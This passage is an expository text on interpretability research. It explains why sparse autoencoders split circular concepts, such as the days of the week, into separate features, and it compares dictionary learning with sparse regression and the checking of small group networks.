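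For example, suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and the penalty is the sum of the active features' strengths, a common choice. A day halfway between two perpendicular directions needs both at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41, while a direction pointing straight at that day needs a strength of only 1. Averaged over the seven days, the penalty is about 1.27 with four directions spaced 90 degrees apart and 1 with seven directions, one for each day. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so training will tend to produce a Monday feature, a Tuesday feature and so on. The angles between the seven directions still preserve the circle, but an analyst who reads the features one at a time will see only the names of seven days.

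*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat a concept as a direction from those that treat it as a point. A direction-based method recovers a circle by finding a few directions whose combinations contain it, while a point-based method places enough landmarks around the circle to reveal its shape. Seven features, one for each day of the week, would be a poor result for a direction-based method but could be a good one for a point-based method.

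### Comparison with sparse regression

The design of the encoder is a closer counterpart to the function library than the dictionary $D$ is. Training finds the values of the entries of $D$ within a family that a person picked, much as an optimizer chose the frequency of the robot arm's sine in the work of Yonezawa and colleagues. In the group networks, the library was the list of things the analysts knew to look for, which were representations for one team and subgroups for the other.

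An encoder that cannot match a concept's shape, such as a ReLU encoder with an inner cluster, is limited in the same way as a function library that lacks a needed term. In both cases the method still returns an answer. Without a sine in its library, the equation search described the pendulum with a linear and a cubic term, and the encoder describes the circle of days of the week with seven directions.

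Low reconstruction error is weak evidence of success, just as low error within the range of the data is weak evidence for a pendulum equation. A large enough dictionary can reconstruct the activations well with features that don't correspond to the concepts. Needing many features to describe a single concept is a warning sign, like having too many terms in the pendulum equation. This sign is ambiguous here too, because a concept with 62 dimensions does need many features.

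The comparison does not extend to what a researcher can do next, because a network's weights are known exactly and can be edited. For the networks that fit their explanation, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned weights with idealized ones, and the loss fell in every case. Jeong and colleagues could also train the network again with part of the proposed answer built in.

The group network's neurons could be measured exactly, so the 12.1% of variation left unexplained was a fixed property of the neurons, and a later explanation could be checked against it. In a physical experiment, that variation might have been mistaken for noise.

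These advantages are greatest for small networks. A computer can try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles in about two seconds, so researchers can check an explanation on every possible input. A language model has far too many possible inputs to list. Researchers can still edit its activations and switch off features, but they see the effects only on the inputs they try. They also have no known group structure from which to work out what shapes its concepts should have, and Hindupur and colleagues write that a complete answer remains elusive.
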